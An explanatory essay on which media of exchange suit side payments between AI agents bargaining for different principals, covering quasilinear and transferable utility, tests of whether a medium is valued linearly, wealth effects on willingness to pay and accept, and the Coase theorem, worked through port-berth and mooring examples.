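# Media of exchange for side payments between AI agents of different principals

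## What a side payment between AI agents is and what its medium must do

A side payment is a transfer of value that one party makes to another so that the other will accept an outcome it would otherwise refuse. Governments make side payments when they subsidise firms that cut their emissions, and a shipping company makes one when it pays a rival to give up a slot at the dock. AI agents that negotiate for different people or firms can make them too. The medium of a side payment is what it is paid in, such as dollars, blockchain tokens, hours of computing time or land. A poor choice of medium can prevent a deal that both sides would have welcomed.

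### Agents, principals and a port berth

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) defines AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. The principal is the person, firm or state that the agent acts for and whose assets it spends. An agent has no settled legal identity that would let it own or owe anything itself. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two possible remedies. The law could tie every contracting agent to an identified human or firm that answers for its actions, or it could give agents a legal personality like a corporation's, with assets that a court can seize. Unless lawmakers give them legal personality, a side payment between agents is in substance a payment between their principals.

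A payment is therefore worth whatever it is worth to the principal, and the agent has to learn that value. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and that such an agent has no reason to prefer $700 to nothing until someone connects the money to its goal.

Take two shipping firms, North and South. South has the right to a port berth on a certain day, and North's agent wants it. The berth is worth $900 to North. Giving it up costs South $500, because South's own ship would have to wait. The $900 is North's reservation price, the most it will pay, and the $500 is South's, the least it will accept. The gap of $400 is the surplus, which a deal leaves the two firms to divide. If North pays an amount t, then

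- North gains 900 − t,
- South gains t − 500,
- and together they gain 400, whatever t is.

Any payment between $500 and $900 leaves both better off. At $700 they split the surplus evenly; at $850 South takes $350 of it.

Agents have already struck such bargains over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company told its model Claude in interviews what they would sell or buy and at what prices. Their agents, each with a $100 budget, then haggled for a week without human sign-off. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees handed over the goods in person, and the company settled the balances by gift card. It also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. The same broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and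 for $38 when the weaker one did. If both prices lay between the two people's reservation prices, both people gained from the sale at either price, and the $27 difference was surplus that moved from one principal to the other.

A side payment can buy an action rather than an object. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper's version, defecting always earns a player 1 unit more than cooperating. Before play, each player signs a binding promise to pay the other 1 unit if the other cooperates. Each player then earns the same by cooperating as by defecting, and a slightly larger promise would make cooperating strictly better. If both cooperate, the two payments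 offset each other.

### Utility that is linear in the medium

The berth calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that each additional dollar is worth as much as the one before it, and the second is that North loses as much by paying a dollar as South gains by receiving it.

The first is quasilinear utility. A party has it when its utility equals the value of the outcome plus the amount of the medium it receives:

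u = v(x) + t

Here x is the outcome, v(x) is what that outcome is worth to the party, and t is the payment the party receives, which is negative if it pays. If North pays South $700 for the berth, North's utility is 900 − 700 = 200, compared with 0 if nothing happens. South's is 0 + 700 = 700, compared with 500 if it keeps the berth. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, interpret the difference between v(x) and the value of the status quo as the party's willingness to pay for the change. Since t does not appear in that difference, willingness to pay cannot depend on how much money the party has. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, illustrate how strong this restriction is with the example of a yacht, which a person with quasilinear utility cannot value more when rich than when poor.

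The second assumption is transferable utility, under which a payment lowers the payer's utility by exactly as much as it raises the receiver's. A payment of p changes each party's utility by βp, with the same β for everyone, so to raise South's utility by k units, North pays k/β and loses k units itself. Setting β = 1 measures all utilities in dollars and gives the formula above. Only money changes hands, and Kaneko and Wooders warn against reading the assumption to mean that utility itself passes between people, or that the theory has to compare one person's happiness with another's. They treat the assumption as a good approximation when payments are small relative to the parties' incomes. On that view, it is a very good approximation for the sale of a berth for $700 but might be a bad one for a state's sale of a province.

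Whether the parties value money in this way is separate from whether they may pay each other. Kaneko and Wooders illustrate this with three voters who choose between x and y by majority. Option x is worth 10 to each of the first two voters and nothing to the third, while y is worth 15 to the third and nothing to the others. Without side payments, the only possible payoffs are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). If side payments are allowed and the voters' preferences stay the same, the first two can choose x and give the third 5 each, which results in (5, 5, 10).

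### What a common medium adds to barter

Suppose North has no money and must offer goods. It needs something worth more than $500 to South and less than $900 to itself. A spare day's use of a crane won't work if South has no cargo to lift. North could find a fuel dealer who needs a crane, trade the crane-day for fuel and offer the fuel to South, provided South wants it. North and South lack what economists call a coincidence of wants, where each side has what the other wants. With a medium that everyone accepts, North can sell the crane-day to anyone who needs it and pay South from the proceeds.

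*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) gives an exact result on the benefit of a common medium. It studies software agents that trade indivisible resources in deals of any size. A deal can include payments of money, which must sum to zero across the agents. An agent accepts a deal only if it gains more value than it pays, or is paid more than the value it loses. Under these rules, any sequence of acceptable deals ends in the allocation with the greatest total value. Sandholm first proved this in 1998 for agents that trade tasks.

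If everyone gains from a deal after payments, total value must have risen, because the payments cancel when the gains are added up. If a deal raises total value, everyone comes out ahead if each agent pays its own gain before payments, less an equal share of the total increase. For the berth, North pays 900 − 200 = $700, and South pays −500 − 200 = −$700, meaning it receives $700. Every acceptable deal therefore raises the total, and because there are only finitely many allocations, trading must eventually stop. It cannot stop short of the maximum, because a better allocation would always support one more acceptable deal.

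Without money, the agents can get stuck. Endriss and colleagues give a case with a single resource, worth 4 to the agent that holds it and 7 to the other. If the other agent paid 5.5 for it, both would gain. Without payment, the holder would lose 4 by giving it up, so it refuses, and the total value stays at 4 when it could be 7. In general, Endriss and colleagues prove only that trade without money ends in a Pareto optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This guarantee is weak, because the stuck allocation already satisfies it, and so does South's keeping the berth. If every agent values each item at either 0 or 1, and a bundle at the sum of its items, they prove that trade without money also reaches the greatest total value, because an agent loses nothing by giving away an item it values at 0.

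The result with money depends on conditions that real agents may not meet. Each agent must have enough money for any deal worth making, which Endriss and colleagues themselves call questionable when the things being traded are resources. Agents must also not let bluffing block a deal: if North's agent pretends the berth is worth only $450, a good deal can fail. And the agents may need complicated deals. In another of the paper's examples, one agent values a pair of resources at 7 together but at only 2 and 3 singly, while the other values them at 8 together and 3 each. Transferring just one resource lowers the first agent's value by 4 or 5 and raises the second's by only 3, so no price benefits both. Selling the pair for 7.5 does benefit both. Agents that trade only one item at a time would miss this deal, though that limit does no harm when a bundle's value is just the sum of the values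 of its parts.

### Whether capable agents would still need money

Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas argue in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* that money will stay even if agents can search for trades far better than people can. Barter may be hard for people because they are bad at search, and an agent that could question thousands of others in seconds might find the fuel dealer, or a chain of ten trades that ends at the berth, and do without money. Krishnan and Imas base their conclusion partly on a trial with agents built on large language models, in which each agent started with one good and succeeded if it got the different good it wanted.

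Pure barter worked in very small groups, but in groups of 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. When the agents could issue IOUs, some trades went through, but the IOUs never circulated as money. When Krishnan and Imas set up an exchange with money, bids and offers, every agent got its good, and effort grew only in proportion to the number of agents. They add that their exchange had no friction, and that differing currencies or cash shortages would complicate a real one.

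A reader objected beneath the essay that agents short of superhuman ability cannot show what superhuman ones would do. The objection seems right, and the trial's results support it. The exchange satisfied everyone, so an allocation that satisfied everyone existed, and an ordinary program with the full list of wants could have found it by tracing who wanted whose good. The barterers and the planner therefore failed at a solvable problem, and better agents might solve it.

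The failure of the IOUs also doesn't extend to all artificial agents. Krishnan told another reader that the agents "never made the leap" to using them as money, but much simpler programs did something similar decades ago. In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) simulated traders that met at random and learned from experience which goods to accept, and certain goods came to serve as money. Those programs had a history of trades that shaped what they did next, something one of the essay's readers thought the language models lacked.

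But better search does not remove the need for side payments. In the case of the resource worth 4 and 7, search would not help, because both agents already know everything and the buyer has no second object to offer. Money helps traders find each other, and it also lets the one who gains compensate the one who loses by the right amount. Clever agents may be able to find each other without money, but to compensate the seller, the buyer still needs something the seller values, delivered now or through a promise the seller can trust. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether that should be money or some form of record-keeping built for agents.

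### The tests of a medium

The medium must meet two main requirements. First, both principals must value it roughly linearly, at least over the range in which their agents are bargaining. Suppose North offers South 350 hours on a graphics processor at a list price of $2 an hour, nominally $700. If South has work for only 200 of those hours and cannot resell the rest, the offer is worth $400 to South, and South's agent should refuse it. Without linearity over that range, neither agent can tell from the quoted amount what the other gains.

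The second is credible delivery. Suppose a payment of t dollars always leaves North but reaches South only with probability q. South then needs qt to exceed $500, while North will not pay more than $900, so a deal requires q above 5/9, or about 56%. At even odds, South would need more than $1,000, so no deal is possible even though both firms value dollars linearly. One way to raise q is an escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the berth changes hands.

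The lesser tests are partly old ones. Jevons (1875), in the chapter *Qualities of the Material of Money*, listed utility and value, portability, indestructibility, homogeneity, divisibility, stability of value and cognizability, meaning that people can easily recognise the stuff. For a side payment between agents the useful checks are these:

| Test | What to ask | How the berth deal could fail |
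|---|---|---|
| Divisibility | Can the buyer pay an amount inside the range? | The medium comes in units worth $450. One is too few for South, and two leave North no gain. |
| Durability | Will the medium keep its value until the seller uses it? | North pays in credits that expire before South has any use for them. |
| Measurability | Can both agents verify how much is on offer? | North offers a stretch of quay that one survey values at $400 and another at $1,000. |
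| Legality | May these principals make and accept this payment? | The port forbids firms to sell their berths to each other. |
| No effect on later bargaining power | Will the payment change what either side can demand next time? | North pays with an asset that it will need in the next negotiation. |

The last test has no counterpart in Jevons's list, and it is the easiest to overlook. Suppose North has a second, smaller berth that is no use for this week's ship. Next month, a berth like South's will again be worth $900 to North, and the small one will be worth $800. North will then pay at most $100 for South's berth if it still has the small one, but up to $900 if it gave the small one away as this week's side payment. The market price of the small berth on the day of the deal might not reflect this difference. Dollars can have a similar effect when the sum is large enough to let the seller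 sit out a later negotiation, but $700 is too little for that between two shipping firms.

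## Testing whether a medium is valued linearly

Economists have worked out exactly when a party values money linearly and when a payment moves utility one for one between parties. No real medium fully meets these conditions, but small payments come close to meeting them, and a short calculation gives the size of the error. The conditions also suggest what to ask a principal before its agent accepts payment in something other than cash.

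### The exact conditions

A party with quasilinear utility has the same reservation price whether it is rich or poor. Kaneko and Wooders prove the converse, given three milder assumptions: the party can rank every combination of outcome and money, it prefers more money to less, and any change of outcome can be offset by some sum of money.

That condition covers only payments that are certain. If a payment might fail to arrive, the party must also be risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between an even chance of two sums and their average for certain. *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money* (Shubik, 1966) shows that a party can have a fixed reservation price without being risk-neutral. If South's utility is the square root of v(x) + t, it will sell the berth for $500 at any level of wealth, yet it will prefer a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The earlier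 result that North's payment must reach South with a probability above 5/9 assumed that both firms were risk-neutral, and a risk-averse South would require a higher probability.

Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that with three or more players, utility is transferable without restriction exactly when every player's utility is linear in money. This equivalence fails with two players. If North and South share a fixed total of money, the payer's loss can equal the receiver's gain at every division even though both utilities are curved, provided that the curves mirror each other. An extra dollar would have to be worth less to North as North gets richer, and more to South as South gets richer. With a third firm, East, a dollar must be worth the same to all three firms at every division. If money moves between North and South while East's holdings stay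 the same, a dollar's worth to East does not change, so its worth to North and South cannot change either, and their utilities must be linear. The two-player exception is of little practical use, since few parties value an extra dollar more as they get richer and most agents deal with more than one counterparty.

Money is worth what it buys, so the condition can also be written in terms of spending. A party's indirect utility is the highest utility it can reach by spending a sum m at prices p. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, prove that, subject to some regularity conditions, utility is transferable in a market if and only if each party i has an indirect utility of the form

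a_i(p) + b(p)·m

The term a_i may differ between parties, but b must be the same for all, so everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. If North would spend 60 cents of it on fuel and 40 cents on wages, so would South, and a payment from one to the other does not change total demand for fuel or labor. Even if utility only needs to be transferable near a single efficient allocation, Bergstrom and Varian show that the same form must hold at prices close to those that support that allocation.

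The linearity condition is easy to meet at one fixed set of prices, because the utility of any party that prefers more money to less can be re-expressed in dollars. It is harder to meet when prices change, because the same dollar scale must still measure each party's utility. After the price of fuel doubles, an extra dollar will not benefit a shipping firm and a hospital equally.

Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, extend the result to groups that share some goods, as North and South might share a dredged channel. Let X stand for the shared goods and ρ for what a party has left to spend on itself. Utility is transferable if and only if each party's best attainable utility can be written as

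α(X, p)·ρ + β_i(X, p)

with the same α for everyone. This is looser than quasilinear utility, because the shared goods may change what a dollar is worth. A deeper channel could make each dollar go further, as long as it does so equally for both firms. When the condition holds, the efficient depth of the channel does not depend on who pays for it, so the agents can settle the depth first and haggle over the money afterwards.

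The reverse inference is unsafe. Chiappori and Gugl construct a couple whose efficient spending on a shared good is the same however they divide the rest. The couple can trade utility at a constant rate, but that rate changes with the price of another good. An agent that finds a constant rate today has therefore learned only that the rate is constant at today's prices. The paper also turns the theorem into a test on spending data. The tester estimates how each party's demand for each private good varies with that party's total private spending, then checks that the relation is a straight line and that the slope is the same for all parties. Demands in one standard model, the linear expenditure system, always pass the straight-line check, but equal slopes require many of the model's coefficients to match across people. Chiappori and Gugl conclude that the main drawback of assuming transferable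 utility is how little it lets the parties differ.

### Why a small payment comes close

Shubik retells Daniel Bernoulli's argument against linear utility over a large range. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payment, and the length has no limit, so a player who valued money linearly would pay any sum to play. Most people would pay very little. Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of the prize, which makes the game worth the same as a guaranteed $4. Shubik considers the choice of the logarithm more or less arbitrary but thinks the case against linearity over a large range is well established.

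An agent can also run out of money. *Marshallian Money, Welfare, and Side-Payments* (Qin, Shapley and Shubik, 2009) shows how a market without side payments becomes one with them when every trader receives some of an ideal money whose marginal utility is constant. There must be enough of this money, and it must be well distributed.

Both problems matter less over a small range. The economist Alfred Marshall treated the value of money as constant when he studied spending on a single item. *Small Income Effects* (Vives, 1987) formalizes this idea by showing that, under certain assumptions about preferences and prices, the effect of income on the demand for goods shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of goods. Quadrupling the number of goods, with each taking a smaller share of the budget, therefore cuts the effect by about half.

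Hayashi (2013) points out in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis* that this defence is awkward, because a good must be negligible to have no income effect, but nobody would care about getting a negligible good. Hayashi responds by letting the good shrink and measuring willingness to pay for it as a density, which has no income effect in the limit. A berth worth $900 is not at that limit, so it matters how far from the limit it is.

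### The size of the error

Let u(m) be the utility that a party gets from wealth m, let w be its wealth before the deal, and let t be the payment. The linear approximation values every dollar like the first one, so it puts the receiver's gain at u′(w)·t. A better estimate of the gain includes the curvature:

u(w + t) − u(w) ≈ u′(w)·t + ½·u″(w)·t²

Dividing by u′(w)·t gives 1 − r·t/2, where r = −u″(w)/u′(w) is the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. The receiver's true gain is therefore below the linear estimate by a fraction of about r·t/2, and the payer's true loss is above it by about the same fraction, because each dollar the payer gives up is worth slightly more than the one before.

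With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, applied to total wealth, u′ = 1/w and u″ = −1/w², so r = 1/w and the error is t/(2w), or half the payment's share of the party's wealth. For a payment of $700 the figures are these:

| Wealth before the deal | Error by the formula | Receiver's true gain is lower by | Payer's true loss is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 35% | 24% | 72% |
| $10,000 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
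| $1 million | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The last two columns use the logarithm itself. At $1,000 the formula is useful only as a warning, because it leaves out the higher-order terms, which matter when the payment is most of what a party owns. From $10,000 upwards it is accurate enough for practical purposes.

These errors can lead agents to see a deal where none is possible. Suppose two agents have learned from small trades what a dollar is worth to their principals, and use that rate to value the berth at $900 for North and $500 for South, a surplus of $400. If each firm has $10 million, those values are correct to within a dollar. If each has only $10,000, North will pay at most $861 and South needs at least $513, so the surplus is $348. If each has $1,000, North will pay at most $593 and South needs at least $649, so no price is acceptable to both firms.

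By the same formula, the payment must be below 2% of the party's wealth to keep the error under 1% with logarithmic utility, so a $700 payment requires wealth of more than $35,000. The right tolerance depends on the surplus. An error of $20 hardly matters when the surplus is $400, but it could eliminate the gain from a deal worth $15 to the two sides together.

The logarithm is only an example. A party whose r is twice as large has twice the error. Shubik also describes a curve, proposed by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, on which each extra dollar is worth more than the last over some range of wealth, perhaps because the money would move a person into a different social position. In that range r is negative, and the linear estimate is too low for the receiver.

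The wealth in the formula should be the principal's. If a firm worth $1 million gives its agent a budget of $1,000, the agent should use $1 million to calculate the error, although the budget still caps what it can offer. Kaneko and Wooders argue that risk neutrality is also a good approximation for a party that can freely borrow and lend sums that are small relative to its income, because it can then smooth its spending over time and only its average gains and losses matter. This argument doesn't apply to a firm that has no credit and is about to miss a payroll, however large its net worth. When one principal is rich and the other poor, each needs its own estimate of the error.

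### Media that can be resold

Shares, tokens and hours of computing time can often be sold for money, which can make a principal's own use for them irrelevant to their value. Suppose anyone can buy or sell time on a graphics processor at $2 an hour, in any amount and without fees. Then 350 hours are worth $700 to every holder. No holder would sell them for less or pay more for them, because it could trade them for $700 on the market. Even if South has no computing to do, it can sell the hours at that price.

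A fixed resale price also meets the requirement that the medium be worth the same to both sides. Without resale, North might have idle hours worth 50 cents each to it and $2 each to South. Paying in hours would then be a profitable trade in itself, and the gain from it would be mixed with the gain from selling the berth. With resale at $2, an hour is worth $2 to both.

The hours are then only as linear as money. If South's wealth is $1,000, $700 worth of hours has the same 24% error as $700 in cash.

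Real markets have a gap between the buying price and the selling price, and within that gap an asset's value again depends on the holder's own needs. In the earlier example, South had work for only 200 of the 350 hours and could not resell the rest. If it can sell the other 150 at $1.20 each, the offer is worth $580 instead of $400, and South should take it. The break-even resale price is about 67 cents an hour. *Why Is There Money?* (Starr, 2001) derives from ordinary price theory that the asset with the lowest trading cost becomes the common medium of exchange, and that economies of scale in trading leave only one such asset. This is a reason to expect ordinary money to have the narrowest gap in most cases, and to put the burden of proof on any other medium.

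The argument fails once the sale itself moves the price. Say that the market pays $2 for the first hour and that every hour sold lowers the price of the next one by a fifth of a cent. By the time South has sold all 350 hours the price is $1.30, and South has collected about $578. It has lost 17.5%, half of the 35% fall in the price. In general, if the price starts at p and drops by k with each unit, then selling q units brings in

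p·q − ½·k·q²

and the fraction lost is k·q/(2p). This has the same form as r·t/2, since in both cases the value of the next unit falls steadily and the average loss is half the final one. When both errors are small they simply add up. A medium with a 3% loss on resale, paid to a principal for whom $700 of cash has a 3% error, is worth about 6% less than its quoted price.

The quoted price of a medium is therefore a poor guide to whether it can carry a large payment. Near that price, the market has to absorb the combined sales of everyone likely to sell at the same time. If 40 agents in a port all receive the same token on settlement day and all want cash, that means absorbing a sale 40 times the size of South's.

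### A procedure for testing a medium

The test begins with the range of payments, which for the berth is $500 to $900. If the agents deal repeatedly and the payments mostly run one way, the range has to cover the running total. For a principal with $10,000, the linear estimate is off by less than 4% after one $700 payment, but it will be badly wrong after ten, which total $7,000.

The next step is to find out what several amounts of the medium are worth to each principal, including amounts at both ends of the range and one or two beyond it. The simplest way is to ask how many dollars the principal would accept in place of 100 hours, 200 hours, 300 hours and so on. Dollars can serve as the measure if the error formula shows that they are close to linear for that principal. If the medium is itself dollars, the tester can instead ask for the principal's reservation price for the berth, then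 ask again supposing that the principal is already several hundred dollars richer or poorer. If the principal values dollars linearly, the price should not change. Where delivery is uncertain, the tester can also ask whether the principal would take an even chance of twice the payment in place of the payment itself.

The order of the questions can distort the answers. *Willingness to pay and size of health benefit*, which uses a survey on the value of fewer days of symptoms, discusses two ways to check whether people will pay more for a bigger benefit. Researchers can ask each person about several sizes of benefit, or ask different people about different sizes. They usually consider the comparison within one person more powerful, but the first answer may anchor the later ones. An AI agent's operator can partly avoid this by putting each amount to a fresh session that has the same information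 about the principal and no memory of the other answers. This measures only what the agent believes about its principal, though, so at least a few of the figures should come from the principal, because an agent that misunderstands the principal's needs will give consistent but useless answers.

Purchase records are another source of evidence. *Is utility transferable?* (Cherchye and colleagues, 2015) derives conditions that a household's recorded purchases must satisfy if its members' utility is transferable, and an earlier version of the paper applies them to a Spanish survey of consumer spending. Few pairs of firms will have joint records suitable for such a test, but a single firm's invoices can show whether it has ever used as much of the medium as the other side is offering.

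A tester can check resale value by getting firm bids on the whole amount and on double that amount, then comparing the average price per unit with the price of a single unit. List prices and the last recorded trade cannot replace these bids. Fees, delays and restrictions on transfer all reduce the resale value. If the provider forbids transfer altogether, the resale value is zero, and the medium is worth only what the principal gains from using it.

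Finally, the tester should check for thresholds and satiation, which a few evenly spaced questions can miss. A threshold is an amount at which the value jumps. For example, a computing job may need 300 hours and be useless with 299, or a debt of $650 may fall due on Friday. Satiation is the point beyond which more of the medium is worth nothing to the holder. The principal's staff will often know where these points are, and the amounts tested should include one just below and one just above each.

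The answers for South might look like any of these, with each figure the number of dollars South would accept in place of the hours:

| Hours offered | Linear | Thin resale market | Work for 200 hours, no resale | One job that needs 300 hours, no resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $190 | $200 | $0 |
| 200 | $400 | $360 | $400 | $0 |
| 300 | $600 | $510 | $400 | $600 |
| 350 | $700 | $578 | $400 | $600 |

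The medium fails the test if the value per hour changes with the number of hours. In the thin market, it falls from $1.90 to $1.65. This failure is mild, and the agents can handle it by bargaining over what the hours will sell for rather than their list price. Where South has work for only 200 hours, the value per hour stays at $2 up to 200 hours and then falls. An agent that tested only 100 and 200 hours would wrongly conclude that South values the hours linearly. No number of hours can buy the berth, because South needs $500 and the hours are never worth more than $400 to it. North would have to add at least $100 in cash, or sell the hours itself and pay in dollars.

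The single job is the riskiest case for an agent that bargains in small steps. If the hours cost North $2 each, an offer of 300 hours costs it $600 and is worth $600 to South, so both sides gain. An offer of 290 hours costs North $580 and is worth nothing to South. North's agent might reasonably offer ten hours fewer to see whether South will accept, and South's agent would be right to refuse.

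## Allowing for the wealth of the principals

How much a principal would pay or accept for a right often depends on the principal's wealth. When this effect is large, the right may stay with whoever held it first, and each deal changes the prices the parties will agree to in the next.

### Whose valuation the agent uses

Suppose a woman lives on a boat, has $10,000 in savings and holds a mooring for a ten-month season. The mooring earns her nothing, but she likes the place. Her utility is the logarithm of her money, plus 0.5 if she has the mooring, so at her present wealth an extra dollar adds about 1/10,000 of a unit. An agent that converts the mooring into dollars at that rate values it at $5,000. If its instructions are to maximise her money, it will then treat every dollar as equally valuable.

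If a stranger offers $5,100, the agent will follow its instructions and sell. Her savings will rise to $15,100, which adds 0.41 to her utility, but she will lose the 0.5 that came from the mooring, so the sale will leave her worse off.

The same instructions would suit a charter company that could earn $5,000 by renting out the mooring, because the company would give up only money by selling. Medema (2020), who surveys sixty years of argument about bargaining over rights, separates bargaining over wealth from bargaining over utility. A party that bargains over wealth can borrow to make a payment, because the deal will bring in more than the payment. The charter company could borrow $4,900 to buy the mooring and repay the loan from the rent, but the boat owner would get a view she enjoys and no income to repay a loan.

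A principal might still prefer an agent that values money linearly, because such an agent can bargain harder. Hadfield and Koh note that principals often gain by delegating to someone less desperate for a deal than they are. In John Nash's model of bargaining, the two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains in utility. If a rich firm and a party with logarithmic utility and only $100 divide a surplus of $400 in this way, the poor party gets about $157. An agent that values money linearly would get it $200. If the poor party had $1,000, it would get about $191 without the agent, so the agent's advantage is small unless the surplus is large relative to the party's wealth.

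If both principals do this, they may lose the deal. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom when principals can choose their agents' preferences freely. In the berth sale described earlier, if South's agent refuses any price below $750 and North's refuses any price above $650, the principals lose the whole $400 surplus.

### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

A party's willingness to pay is its reservation price for a right that it does not have, and its willingness to accept is its reservation price for a right that it holds. For the boat owner, let w be her savings and a the utility of the right. The highest price p that she would pay and the lowest price s that she would accept both leave her utility unchanged:

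ln(w − p) + a = ln(w), so p = w·(1 − e^(−a))

ln(w + s) = ln(w) + a, so s = w·(e^a − 1)

With $10,000 in savings, and with one month at the mooring worth a tenth of the season, the prices are these:

| Right | Utility | Linear estimate | Most she would pay | Least she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.05 | $500 | $488 | $513 |
| Whole season | 0.5 | $5,000 | $3,935 | $6,487 |

She has the same savings whether she is buying or selling, but as a seller she also has the mooring, and this extra wealth accounts for the whole gap between her two prices. Weber (2003) shows that either price can be computed from the other if one knows how it varies with income. Here, she would be as well off with $16,487 in savings and no mooring as she is with $10,000 and the mooring. She would then pay up to $6,487 for the season, the same sum she would demand as a seller with $10,000.

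Robert Willig showed in 1976 that the gap is small for most changes in market prices. Let A be the area under the ordinary demand curve over the price change, m the consumer's income and η the income elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%. Willingness to pay is below A, and willingness to accept is above it, by a fraction of about

η·A/(2m)

Willig bounded this fraction using the lowest and highest values of η over the range of prices. The approximation is good if the fraction is below about 5%. With quasilinear utility, η is zero and the gap disappears.

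The same arithmetic works for the mooring if A is the linear estimate, m is the owner's savings and η is the elasticity of her willingness to pay with respect to her savings. Here η is 1 because the price she would pay is proportional to her savings. For one month the fraction is 2.5%, and the resulting estimates of $487.50 and $512.50 are almost exactly right. For the season the fraction is 25%, which is well outside the range where the approximation is good, and the estimates of $3,750 and $6,250 are each about $200 too low.

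Errors also arise when an ordinary good takes up a large share of income. *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem* (Lozada, 2020) gives the example of a consumer who has $2 and spends half of it on cheese. According to the ordinary demand curve, going from a quarter of a pound to a third is worth about 29 cents, but the consumer would pay only 25 cents.

The gap can also be far larger than Willig's formula implies when the right has no close substitute. People can pay only what they have or can borrow, but they can demand any amount as compensation. If the mooring were worth 3 units of utility to the boat owner, she would pay at most $9,502 for it but would want $190,855 to give it up.

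People ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, even where wealth effects should be negligible. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, call this gap in experiments and surveys a troubling anomaly for the standard model of the consumer. One explanation is the endowment effect: people value a thing more because they own it. If an agent asks its principal for a selling price, the answer will reflect this effect as well as the effect of wealth. The agent should therefore also ask for a buying price and compare the gap between the two with the one the formula predicts. If the gap is much larger than predicted, the principal may want to reconsider the figures before the agent turns down an offer.

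### How the starting allocation can decide the outcome

Suppose the charter company values a season's use of the mooring at $5,000, whether it is buying or selling. If the boat owner holds the mooring, she will not sell for less than $6,487, which is more than the company will pay. If the company holds the mooring, she will pay at most $3,935, which is less than the company will accept. In either case, whoever starts with the mooring keeps it.

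If she has less than about $7,700 in savings, she would sell to the company, and if she has more than about $12,700, she would buy from it. Between those amounts, neither can buy the other out.

This is a counterexample to part of the Coase theorem. According to the theorem, parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, and it will be the same outcome whoever holds the right at the start. The outcome for the mooring is efficient, since no trade could benefit both sides, but it depends on who holds the right at the start.

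*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts a proof by Leonid Hurwicz that the second claim depends on quasilinear preferences when the parties trade through a medium of exchange. Hurwicz's 1995 model has a polluter, a victim, money and a stock of tradable pollution rights. Francis Edgeworth had found in 1891 that a constant marginal utility of money was sufficient for the result, and Hurwicz argued that it was also necessary. *Detrimental externalities, pollution rights, and the 'Coase theorem'* (Tian and Chipman, 2011) questions Hurwicz's argument and offers a different condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

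A weaker condition can be enough because wealth effects can cancel out, as they did for the two firms that shared a dredged channel. The richer either firm is, the more it will pay for a deeper channel, but when money moves from one to the other, one firm's willingness to pay rises by exactly as much as the other's falls. Medema describes a general result of this kind by Theodore Bergstrom. The result doesn't cover the mooring, because the boat owner values it more as her savings grow, and nothing on the company's side offsets the increase.

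Coase replied to critics that income effects "will normally be so insignificant that they can be safely neglected". Medema answers that a theorem has to hold always, not just "normally". But someone choosing a medium cares about the size of the effect, and for the single month Coase's reply is reasonable. The starting allocation could decide who gets that month only if the other party's valuation fell within a $25 range, from $488 to $513. For the season, the corresponding range is more than $2,500 wide.

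Defenders of the theorem also argue that nobody can take away a fully specified right without paying full compensation, and that changing who holds it therefore leaves wealth unchanged. This works in the example, because if the port authority gives the boat owner's mooring to the company and pays her $6,487, she can offer up to that much to get it back, and the company will sell. But an authority that hands out moorings for the first time owes nobody compensation, so its choice can permanently decide who has them.

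The problem is also less serious in a large market than between two parties. Medema cites Russell's finding that, in a competitive market with many participants, enough variety in their preferences can preserve the second claim. A right can also stay with its original holder without a wealth effect. McKelvey and Page showed that when two parties with quasilinear utility hide their valuations from each other, bargaining is biased towards the party that starts with the right. Before blaming wealth for a failed deal, an operator should check whether the two agents' reservation prices leave no room for one.

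### What repeated deals do to prices

Suppose the boat owner sells the season one month at a time, always for the least she would accept, and her savings change in no other way. The first month costs the buyer $513. She then has $10,513, so she wants $539 for the second month, and by the tenth she wants $804. The ten payments add up to $6,487, the same amount she would have demanded for the whole season at once. If her agent kept selling at $513, it would collect only $5,127, and she would end up worse off than if she had sold nothing. The agent should recalculate her price after each sale.

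A second boat owner with the same preferences and savings but no mooring would pay up to $488 for the first month. If this owner pays the highest acceptable price each time, the tenth month sells for only $311 and leaves savings of $6,065.

These two owners started with the same amount of money and now value it very differently. Suppose the poorer one is given an extra month at another mooring, which would add 0.05 to either owner's utility. The poorer owner would sell it for $311 or more, and the richer one would pay up to $804. They will probably make a deal that benefits both, but the month then goes to the richer owner even though both would enjoy it equally.

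Lozada objects to calling such an outcome objectively efficient. Which allocations are efficient generally depends on how income is distributed, and a rule that counts every dollar equally gives more weight to people who have more dollars. The objection applies to a marketplace or mediator that allocates rights by comparing dollar bids and presents the result as neutral between rich and poor, but not to the sale itself, which both owners want.

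### Welfare weights

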